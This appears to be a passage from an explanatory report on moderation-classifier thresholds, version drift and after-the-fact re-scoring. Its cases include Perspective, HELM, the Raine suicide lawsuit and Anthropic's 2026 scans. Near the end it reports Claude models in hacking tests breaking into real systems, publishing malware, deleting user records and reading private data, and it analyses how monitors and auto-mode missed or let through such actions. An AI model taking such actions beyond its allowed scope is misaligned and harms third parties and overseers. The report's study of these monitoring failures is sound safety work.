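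Errors of 0.03 are realistic only if the classifier hasn't changed. Pozzobon and colleagues tested the effect of classifier changes on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators had scored the texts with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023 and counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

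The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The creators had picked 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the scale, but by 2023 only 5,228 sentences still scored 0.75 or more.

Some scores moved across almost the whole scale. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A sentence with an obscene insult rose from 0.11 to 0.89. These are the largest changes in the collection, and they look like improvements, but they make the new scores useless as evidence about old decisions. If a website had blocked the football sentence in 2020 at a threshold of 0.5, someone who re-scored it in 2023 would have found 0.01 and might have blamed a blocklist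 instead of the classifier's error.

The changes also affected HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that had used Perspective to measure how often 37 language models produced toxic text. HELM scored each model's text when it added the model and did not update the results. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the text in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. In the ranking, which lists less toxic models first, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its answers were the same.

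Pozzobon and colleagues asked classifier providers to label each version and tell users about updates. They advised researchers to publish their models' answers with the scores and the scoring date, and to re-score old answers before comparing them with new ones. For benchmarks like HELM, they recommended keeping a control set of texts and scoring it again whenever a new model joins. If those scores change, the benchmark's maintainers should re-score all the earlier models. Re-scoring makes models comparable by putting them all on the same scale, but an operator investigating an incident needs the old scores as evidence and would lose that evidence by overwriting them.

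Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Users could never request an older version, so the scores from 2020 were already impossible to reproduce in 2023. After the shutdown, users won't be able to get new scores either. An operator with an unresolved case has less than three months to get a score from the latest version.

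Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public data sets. An operator can run a replacement classifier on the same texts and find the threshold at which it flags about as many of them as Perspective did. The archive contains only scores and identifiers, so the operator has to obtain the texts separately. The operator also can't use the archive to find out how Perspective would have scored its own private messages.

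### How an upgrade can cause a threshold failure

A new version of a classifier can be just as good as the old one at telling harmful messages from harmless ones and still make the existing threshold wrong. For example, the operator of the invented filter installs a new version that applies temperature scaling, the correction for overconfidence described earlier, with a constant of 2.7. This changes the messages' scores but not their order.

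| Old score | New score | Flagged before, at 0.80 | Flagged now, at 0.80 | Flagged now, at 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.81 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.85 | 0.66 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.74 | 0.60 | No | No | No |
| 0.12 | 0.32 | No | No | No |

The operator leaves the threshold at 0.80, which now works like a threshold of about 0.98 did before the upgrade. Harmful messages that used to score 0.85 or 0.95 now get through. This is a threshold failure, because a threshold of 0.63 would catch them with the same 200 false alarms a day as before. But the record of settings shows no change to the threshold, and the misses began on the day of the upgrade, so the operator may well blame the new version and have it retrained.

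OpenAI warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. For example, a developer who kept an old threshold when OpenAI introduced the newly calibrated scores of its 2024 model was applying it to a different scale. Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering a single "latest" name whose underlying model can change, but a developer can avoid an unplanned change by requesting the dated model.

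Before switching to a new version, an operator should run both versions on the same traffic for a few days and compare their recall at an equal number of false alarms, as in the earlier comparison of two months. If recall is the same, the upgrade only changed the scale of the scores, and the operator only has to move the threshold.

The changes in Perspective between 2020 and 2023 went beyond a change of scale. The football sentence fell from far above the obscene one to far below it, so no new threshold could have restored the old decisions on both. When the old version is gone, an investigator can run messages with logged scores through the new version and compare the two rankings. If the order has barely changed, the investigator can convert new scores into approximate old ones. If messages that now score 0.63 used to score anything from 0.30 to 0.95, the new score is almost no help in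 inferring the old decision.

### Testing for unannounced changes

A developer who uses a vendor's classifier may not learn that it has changed. Dai and colleagues built a system that looks for such changes by sending the same texts repeatedly. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. In the summer of 2025, they sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation service every week and to several chatbots every two weeks.

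The moderation service flagged 2.4% of the pages on average. Dai and colleagues write that the service stayed constant between public updates, but one of their tables lists 92 pages, or 2.95%, with inconsistent results across collection periods. Some of these pages may have scored so close to OpenAI's threshold that small variations changed the flag. The table may also include results from the older model, in which case the differences could reflect a known change of version. Comparing the scores would help tell these explanations apart, because small variations near the threshold would change a page's score by only a few hundredths, while a new version could change many pages' scores by much more.

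The system also shows why it helps to test the filter separately from the chatbot. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while the moderation service did not flag more of the Israel-related pages. A developer who saw only that more requests were failing could have adjusted the filter's threshold, which would have made no difference.

An operator can do the same with a control set of a few hundred messages, many of them close to the threshold, and keep them out of the training data. For the chatbots, Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly tests would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and that repeating each request to measure random variation could multiply this by a hundred. OpenAI's moderation service is free, so a developer can test every day and run each text several times.

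Regular tests also help to date a change. If the control set gave the usual scores on June 1 and different ones on June 8, the vendor probably changed the classifier between those dates. An investigator with a message from May can then compare its logged score with others from before the change. The investigator can't tell which version scored a message from June 4, but daily tests would have narrowed the uncertain period to one day.

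## Moderation scores in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that the conversations continued even though OpenAI's filter detected the danger. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

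The figures in the Raine complaint are still allegations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the suit among the cases in a November 2025 motion for coordination. The court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 by December 1, 2026, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and strict product liability covers only products.

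### The scores in the complaint

The scores appear in paragraphs 73 to 76 of the family's amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, from October 2025. The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation technology analysed every message and uploaded image and assigned probability scores for self-harm and other categories. The technology flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam's final photograph, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm "according to OpenAI's Moderation API".

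The family also alleges that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations, and that this "would have revealed" clear warning signs. The wording suggests they don't claim OpenAI ran such an analysis. In later paragraphs they allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation with Adam, although it blocks requests for copyrighted text.

The lawyers cite OpenAI documentation listing an accuracy of up to 99.8% in detecting self-harm. But a filter with high accuracy can still have low recall, meaning that it misses many of the harmful messages. Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, so 20 flags a week would be less than 1% of the total. Recall can't be calculated from the 377 flags, because the four paragraphs don't include a count of harmful messages that went unflagged.

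### Flagged messages without an intervention

The single-item test compares a score with the threshold in use, which these paragraphs don't give. But a flagged message has by definition reached the threshold for a flag, so none of the 377 flagged messages is a miss. If OpenAI should have intervened over any of them and didn't, that is an action failure.

A company can set different thresholds for flagging a message and for intervening. It might flag messages at 30% to collect statistics, display a crisis line at 60% and call in a human reviewer at 95%. In this case, 196 flagged messages did not score above 50%, so the threshold for a flag must have been 50% or lower if each score belongs to the category that the filter flagged. The table shows how many of the flagged messages would have led to an intervention under different rules.

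| Rule for intervening | Flagged messages that meet it |
|---|---|
| Score above 90% | 23 |
| Score above 50% | 181 |
| Any flag | 377 |
| No intervention set | 0 |

The family alleges that OpenAI "chose not to deploy" its interventions for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which is the case described in the last row. If so, a different threshold would have changed nothing. But the alleged scores also fit another explanation, in which OpenAI had an intervention but reserved it for scores above, for example, 98%. A lower threshold might then have triggered it for some or all of the 23 highest-scoring messages.

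Whether OpenAI could have used a lower threshold depends on the intervention and on how many other people's messages score as high. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a study of how well filters measure suicide risk, cites an OpenAI figure of more than 1.2 million users a week whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Reviewing each of them once a week would take about 170,000 reviews a day. If a reviewer could handle 100 a day, OpenAI would need about 1,700 reviewers on duty every day, before counting any false alarms. Displaying a crisis line takes almost no resources, so OpenAI could accept far more false alarms with that intervention.

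A pattern of flags, instead of a single score, can also trigger an intervention. A rule that sends an account to a reviewer after ten flags in a week would not have applied in December, when there were two or three flags a week, but would have applied in April, when there were 20 a week, even if no message had scored above 50%.

It also matters who wrote the flagged messages, which paragraph 74 leaves unclear. OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, the day the family sued, describes automatic blocking for ChatGPT's answers but not for users' messages. If Adam wrote the flagged messages, that block did not apply to them, though the company says it trains ChatGPT to respond with empathy and direct people to help. If ChatGPT wrote them, the filter should have blocked any that went against the model's safety training. Some flagged answers could have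 been harmless, such as a referral to a crisis line that mentions suicide.

### The photograph that scored 0%

If the lawyers rounded the score to the nearest whole number, the reported 0% could be any score below 0.5%. A threshold low enough to flag the photograph would almost certainly flag a lot of harmless content too. Under the single-item test, the miss is a classifier failure if the classifier received the right input and the category covered the image.

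The classifier may not have recognised what the photograph showed. Or it may have recognised the object and correctly placed it outside the category, since the photograph showed no person or injury and a category written for depictions of self-harm might not include it. OpenAI's public model returns a zero for hate in images because it does not check images for hate. The score here probably has a different cause, because OpenAI's 2024 announcement of that model lists self-harm among the harms it can detect in images.

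The third possibility is missing context. Adam's messages alongside the photograph made its purpose clear, and the family stresses that OpenAI's systems had months of earlier conversation. But Krishnan and colleagues point out that a moderation service of this kind scores one message at a time. An investigator could score the photograph alone, then with the accompanying message, then with the preceding conversation. If the score rises sharply, the classifier needed more context. If it stays near zero, the investigator should look at the category's definition and the classifier's training.

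The classifier's score was zero, but according to the chat quoted in the complaint, ChatGPT correctly identified the object in the photograph. One part of the system therefore had information that could have prompted an intervention. Possible repairs include retraining the classifier and letting the chatbot's own model trigger an alert.

### Logged or regenerated

All of this assumes that the scores came from the filter that ran while Adam was using ChatGPT. The family's lawyers introduce them as "what OpenAI's own systems recorded", and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had found the 377 messages. But the lawyers don't explain in the four paragraphs how they obtained the scores, and some details suggest that they regenerated at least some of them.

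The lawyers attribute the photograph's score to the Moderation API, which any developer can use. The figure of 377 was already public on August 27, 2025, the day after the suit began and about three months before OpenAI answered it, so the lawyers probably did not get the figure from OpenAI through discovery. They had chats from Adam's devices, which his parents had searched after his death.

The complaint also says OpenAI's systems tracked 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT in real time. Anyone with the transcripts could count these mentions, so the lawyers may have presented their own analysis as OpenAI's record. Tech Policy Press calls this part of the suit "an analysis of the performance of text and image risk assessments". That description is consistent with re-scoring but doesn't prove it.

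The evidence leans towards re-scoring for the photograph and is less clear for the messages. The difference affects what each figure can show.

| Alleged score | If ChatGPT's filter logged it | If the lawyers regenerated it with the public API |
|---|---|---|
| 23 messages above 90% | The filter detected the content, so the fault lies in the rule for intervening or in the action | A public OpenAI tool can detect the content, but ChatGPT's filter may have scored it lower |
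| 196 flagged messages not above 50% | ChatGPT's threshold for a flag was 50% or lower | The public API's threshold is 50% or lower, and ChatGPT's is unknown |
| Photograph at 0% | The filter missed it because of the classifier, the category or missing context | The public API misses it with the input that the lawyers supplied |

The family's case depends partly on what OpenAI knew. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a one-page summary of the amended complaint, describes a change in legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Scores logged at the time would show that OpenAI's software had detected the danger, but not that any employee had seen the scores. Scores regenerated later would support only the weaker claim that OpenAI had a tool that could detect it.

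If the lawyers used the public API, version drift is a smaller problem than usual. The dated public model is from September 2024, the month Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, and Dai and colleagues found the service largely stable in the summer of 2025. A score from that summer may therefore be close to what the same service would have returned in April.

The larger uncertainty is whether ChatGPT used that model. The family describes the Moderation API as a core component of ChatGPT, while OpenAI's August post refers only to "our classifiers". The post also describes a classifier that estimates severity, whereas the public API's scores express how likely a violation is. The post may be loosely worded, or ChatGPT may have used a different classifier.

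OpenAI has given the chat transcripts to the court, so an expert with access could run every message through the dated public model. If the results are far from 377, 181 and 23, the figures probably came from another classifier or from different inputs. If they are close, the lawyers probably regenerated the scores, unless ChatGPT used the same model. In that case, only OpenAI's logs, if it kept them, could show which scores existed at the time.

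### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the suit on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that Adam's full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. It wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI also accused him of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures.

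In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats without enough context. It filed the transcripts under seal. In a December 17 update, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

None of these arguments depends on a moderation score. The claim about referrals is the most relevant to the filter, because a referral to a crisis line could be the intervention that followed a flag. Even if 100 referrals had each followed a different flagged message, 277 flagged messages would have had no referral. But OpenAI says in its August post that the referral logic is "built into model behavior", so ChatGPT can make a referral without a flag. To find out whether the filter contributed to any referrals, an investigator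 would have to match each flag with the answer that came next.

If Adam's alleged bypassing involved disguising some of his requests, the classifier may have scored them lower than plain ones. That would explain some low scores, but not why nothing happened after the high ones.

### When tuning the thresholds would work

OpenAI's August post refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" but does not name Adam Raine. The company acknowledges that its systems sometimes failed to block content they should have, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". Its stated remedy is tuning the thresholds "so protections trigger when they should".

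The company blames the classifier but plans to adjust the threshold. Adjusting the threshold can help only with harmful content that still scores higher than almost all harmless content, as message A did in the earlier example. The photograph scored near zero, so it is more like message B, which no tolerable threshold would have caught.

A lower threshold also helps only if reaching it triggers some action. In the same post, OpenAI describes human review for users who plan to harm other people, but not for users at risk of harming themselves. The company says it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. If no human review existed for self-harm, a lower threshold would not have sent Adam's messages to a reviewer.

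OpenAI also says that parts of the model's safety training can degrade in long conversations, another weakness that thresholds don't directly address. ChatGPT might mention a crisis line at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. A filter that scores each answer separately could still catch that answer, because the length of the conversation wouldn't affect the score. It would be less useful against an answer that looks harmless on its own and is dangerous only because of what the user wrote earlier.

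The post contains no thresholds, error rates or counts of false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's fix would have caught the content its filter missed, or how much harmless content the fix would block.

### A policy score is not a clinical assessment

OpenAI could not have judged how much danger Adam was in from a moderation score, even a correct one above 90%. A clinician needs to know how severe the risk is and how soon to act, but the score only estimates the probability of a policy violation. Krishnan and colleagues measured the gap between policy scores and clinical severity on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist assigned each post one of four severity levels based on an established clinical scale.

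| Level | What the post shows | Posts | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide without a clear personal risk | 127 | Make resources available |
| Ideation | Passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress | 54 | Direct contact, a safety plan and follow-up |
| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts with signs of intent | 123 | Prompt evaluation |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or acute danger | 212 | Emergency care |

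The API doesn't return these levels, so the researchers converted its self-harm scores using hand-picked cut-offs. In one version they took the higher of the scores for self-harm and for intent, and set the cut-offs at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. A second version, which used a weighted average of three self-harm scores, did slightly better overall. They measured performance with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really belong in the class:

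F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second version had an F1 of 0.860 at separating the two upper levels from the two lower ones. Labelling every post as high-risk would already give an F1 of 0.787, because about 65% of the posts belong to the upper levels. Averaged over the four separate levels, the API's F1 was only 0.395. It placed 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt level.

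The best language model in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a prompt containing the clinical definitions, scored 0.562 on the four levels. It scored 0.836 on the simpler split, slightly worse than the API.

Some of the API's errors may come from the cut-offs, which the researchers chose by looking at the scores for the same posts. Better cut-offs could improve the result, but the scores for neighbouring levels overlap so much that no fixed cut-off separates them cleanly. So an operator who wants to send only the most urgent cases to emergency care can't rely on a higher cut-off alone.

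One psychiatrist wrote the study's definitions, rated all 516 posts and wrote the prompt. This favours the models that received the prompt. Two other psychiatrists never differed from him by more than one level, but they rated a sample of only 20 posts. Every post came from a forum about suicide, so the results don't show how well the API finds such messages in ordinary traffic. The ratings are also judgments of single posts, so they don't show what happened to the people who wrote them.

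Since January 2026, California law has required operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and to refer users who express it to crisis services. Judging by this study, policy scores alone would be a poor measure of how severe that ideation is.

### The Jane Doe suit

Another suit against OpenAI alleges a failure that happened after the classifier and the initial account deactivation had both worked. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on April 9, 2026, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged him in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. The next day, a human reviewer decided that the deactivation was a mistake and restored the account. She alleges that she reported him to OpenAI that November, and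 that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing to restrict his account. Police arrested him in January 2026.

If Doe is right, a better classifier or a lower threshold would not have kept the account closed, because a person overruled the system. The reviewer could have been right that the flag for mass casualty weapons was a false alarm and still have overlooked the stalking. An investigator would need to know what the reviewer read and whether the review covered only the flagged category. Doe doesn't have direct access to the chat logs, and her allegations rest partly on emails with OpenAI that the man copied to her.

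## Anthropic's after-the-fact scans in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic twice searched its stored records for harm it might have missed because its filters had not been in place. The first search covered contractors' conversations with its models, and the second covered tests in which the models were given hacking exercises. In both cases Anthropic still had the text but no classifier scores from the time, so nobody could compare a logged score with a threshold.

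### Eleven months without a biology filter

Anthropic collects feedback on its models from contractors who work for outside vendors. In August 2026 it published one of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its own models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report discloses that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers. The vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a long commentary on the full document,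 gives the same figures.

The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the classifiers' logging, so no flag reached a reviewer.

The Next Web reports both that the classifiers did not run and that "flagged traffic" went unrecorded, which leaves some doubt about whether the classifiers produced results that the software then discarded. If they did, this was an action failure; otherwise, the filter never ran. Retraining the classifier or changing the threshold would not have fixed either problem.

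The missing logs made the mistake hard to notice, because a log with no flags looked the same as one from a platform where nobody had asked for anything dangerous. But some contractors were red-teaming, or deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of the model, so the absence of any flags should have looked odd. A filter that flagged 0.1% of exchanges, the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed for newer Anthropic classifiers, would have produced about 133,000 flags. A daily count of flags for each platform might have exposed the gap within days. Sending a known harmful test message through each platform would also have exposed it.

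Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, lists real-time classifiers among the protections against known chemical and biological weapons and rates the risk "very low but not negligible". According to the report, Anthropic assesses these classifiers through bug bounties and red-teaming. Such tests measure how well a classifier handles the traffic it receives, but they can't reveal a platform whose traffic never reaches it. In August, Anthropic changed February's rating to "low" and acknowledged that the earlier report had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, calls the change quiet and retroactive.

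### What the scan found

Because the classifiers had left no flags, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5, one of its language models, read every message that people had sent through the platforms during the gap and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The table is based on The Next Web's figures.

| Who wrote the flagged transcripts | Transcripts | Read by staff |
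|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None mentioned |
| Contractors in red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractors | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But thezvi thinks a single exchange could help a great deal if the person lacks only one particular piece of knowledge.

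The red-teaming transcripts are a weak point. In a footnote, Anthropic says that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's questions would then have looked like part of the job. Staff read only 30 of these 378 transcripts. Finding nothing concerning in those 30 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378. Reading the other 348 would have taken staff about four times as long as the review they did, which seems justified given the footnote.

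The scan addressed one of the three questions that re-scoring can answer: whether the messages were harmful. It did not estimate the scores that the original classifiers would have given them. Sonnet 5 is a different model and worked from a prompt. It also read only the human side of each conversation, so it could have missed a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question.

To find out how much protection was lost because of the gap, Anthropic would have to run the classifier versions from those eleven months on the stored text, with the thresholds it used at the time. If those classifiers would have passed all of the ambiguous conversations, the gap made no difference to those conversations. If they would have flagged thousands of transcripts that Sonnet 5 labeled safe, staff would have a second list to check. Staff would learn more about the safeguard from either result than from the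 count of 1,197.

### How much the scan could have missed

The Next Web gives no recall for the scan, so 62 flagged transcripts with no clear misuse could mean that there was none or that Sonnet 5 overlooked it. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the other contractors held m harmful conversations, and the scan had a chance r of flagging each one. The chance that it flagged none of them is

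(1 − r)^m

The next table gives the largest number of harmful conversations for which that chance is still at least 5%.

| Recall of the scan | Harmful conversations it could plausibly have missed altogether |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |

Even a poor scan would therefore almost certainly have found something if contractors had misused the models hundreds of times. A scan is much weaker evidence against rare misuse, because one with 50% recall has an even chance of missing a single harmful conversation. A filter against biological weapons is meant to stop even one such conversation.

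The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. If one contractor had written all their requests in a language that Sonnet 5 reads badly, the scan could have missed every one of that person's conversations.

A plain random sample would again be of little use, because even if 1,000 unflagged exchanges contained nothing harmful, there could still be about 400,000 harmful ones among the 133 million. It would be more useful to loosen the prompt so that Sonnet 5 also flagged medium-risk conversations, and to have experts read a sample of those, much like sampling by score band.

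Anthropic may already have the data for a better estimate. It could count the red-teaming conversations about biological weapons on the platforms and calculate the share that Sonnet 5 flagged. Recall on this kind of conversation was about 95% if the 378 flagged conversations came from a total of 400, but only 19% if they came from 2,000. The estimate would be approximate, because red-teamers may word their requests differently from real attackers, but it would still be useful.

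Scanning these records can't find harm on a platform that Anthropic has forgotten about, and the company says the discovery makes other similar problems more likely. One had already come to light on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model, and used it for work outside their assignments. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers that could block anything. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

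### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The second inquiry concerned capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave them access. Anthropic had also deliberately turned off the cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic's September assessment (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models then broke into real systems.

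Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it used a leaked password or key to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, and it downloaded and deleted user records. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to someone else's machine and read one person's private information. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

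Anthropic found the incidents in stages, and the number of transcripts it searched grew enormously.

| Search | Transcripts | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000 | 3 |
| August, transcripts missed in July | Not given | 1 more |
| Final search, first stage | About 481 million | Passed 9.2 million to the second stage |
| Final search, second stage | 9.2 million | The same 4, and none of similar or worse severity |

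The July search missed the fourth incident because its transcript was not among the 141,000. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find transcripts of tests that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked some. A better review of the 141,000 would not have helped, because the second stage of a two-stage filter checks only what the first stage passes on.

The first stage of the final search looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and forwarded about 1.9% of the transcripts to Claude. This is sensible because a model that attacks an outside system usually leaves that system's address in the transcript.

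The final search found all four known incidents, which is weak evidence of good recall, because a search with 50% recall would find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about all four before it started, so they were not an independent test. It could have added invented transcripts of milder or differently worded attacks and counted how many both stages caught.

### Which classifiers would have stopped them

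After the searches, Anthropic ran several of its classifiers and monitors on transcripts of the first three incidents. It did not report results for the early version of Opus 4.6. The percentages in the table are shares of each model's turns or actions.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers of three released models | Blocked, over 40% of turns flagged | Blocked, over 40% of turns flagged | Blocked, over 40% of turns flagged |
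| Auto mode in Claude Code | Stopped, 66% of actions denied | Stopped, 55% of actions denied | Mostly not stopped, 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor | Probably missed, about 1% of actions flagged | Flagged, about 50% of actions | Flagged |

The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are meant to stop customers from using Claude for attacks, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. Auto mode, part of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, checks actions before they happen and blocks the dangerous ones, but lets the model carry on with something else. The offline monitor scans transcripts afterwards, so it can alert staff but can't block anything. An alert could still have helped in these incidents because the runs lasted so long.

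Anthropic also tested monitors that it had built in response to the incidents to detect attempts to leave a test environment. It says they catch these behaviours "reliably" but gives no rate. A better test would use incidents that nobody had in mind when designing the monitors.

The safeguards respond differently to a flag, and the response matters as much as how often they flag. Auto mode denied 7% of the internal model's actions. If a single denial had ended the session, as a flag from a cyber classifier does, the model would have had less than a 3% chance of getting through 50 actions. Auto mode instead asks the user for approval after three denials in a row. If denials were spread at random, 1,000 actions would have about a 25% chance of including such a run. These numbers are rough because real denials probably come in clusters, but a stricter response to denials might have stopped the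 internal model with the same classifier and threshold.

### What "would have blocked" establishes

Anthropic's claim that its cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents means that the current versions, at current thresholds, flag the stored transcripts. The scans test whether today's filter would catch the same behaviour. Anthropic had turned the classifiers off during the incidents, so the scans can't explain why nobody caught the behaviour at the time.

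The claim is also less impressive for a test than for an ordinary customer. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while still processing the instructions. Anthropic thinks they triggered because the instructions describe an offensive hacking exercise. The classifiers would presumably have stopped a harmless run of the same exercise just as quickly. Because the cyber classifiers and auto mode flag so much in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic doesn't use them there.

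To deal with this, Anthropic also scored the models' actions without the instructions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, but these included many turns from before the model had reached the public internet. The classifiers evidently recognise hacking, which is useful against a customer who wants to attack someone but does not help to distinguish an authorised exercise from one that has gone wrong. To distinguish them, Anthropic would need to compare the flag rates before and after each model reached a real target, or run the same classifiers on exercises that stayed within bounds.

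Anthropic publishes neither the scores nor the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly the classifiers caught any particular turn. The number of flagged turns partly makes up for the missing scores, because a session would get through only if every one of its flagged turns fell below the threshold. Three classifiers also agreed. The result would probably be the same after a small adjustment, but it might not be with a new version trained on different examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one such retrained classifier, which blocks fewer harmless requests.

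The missing scores matter more for the incident that the offline monitor would probably have missed. A flag rate of about 1% is consistent with either a threshold failure or a classifier failure. Anthropic says it will improve the monitor and has meanwhile added another offline classifier for incidents of this kind.

Even if the offline monitor flags a transcript, staff may never see the flag. According to thezvi's summary of the August report, Anthropic's monitor for its own staff's AI agents is based on Claude Opus 4.8 and covers a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discards most of the real problems, and staff then review around 50 cases a week. The evaluations in which the incidents happened had even less coverage. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*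 (2026), Anthropic writes that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally had automated systems review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. So a monitor that "would have flagged" an incident might not have been run on the transcript in practice.

A replay also cannot show what a model would have done after a block. In the real run, Mythos 5 continued after each action that auto mode would have denied. Anthropic therefore restarted the models from the point of a block in a small number of trials. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, and the internal model rarely continued. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic says it did not test enough to know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

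### Who could check the results

Both inquiries began with Anthropic examining its own records with its own models, but outsiders had more opportunity to check the second.

| | Human feedback platforms | Cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|---|
| Why no classifier blocked anything | A setting turned blocking off by mistake | Anthropic turned the safeguards off on purpose |
| What Anthropic had kept | Conversations, without classifier flags | Transcripts, without results from the classifiers it tested later |
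| What it produced afterwards | Judgments of harm from Sonnet 5 | A search for incidents, plus flags from current classifiers |
| What outsiders received | Totals and a summary of the review | Flag rates, excerpts and one transcript |
| Independent review | None requested when the report came out | An agreement with METR |

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report while the company was revising it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence in that section. The review deals with AI systems that speed up AI research, not with biological weapons, so it does not assess the biology classifiers, which were still off on the feedback platforms when Anthropic wrote its report.

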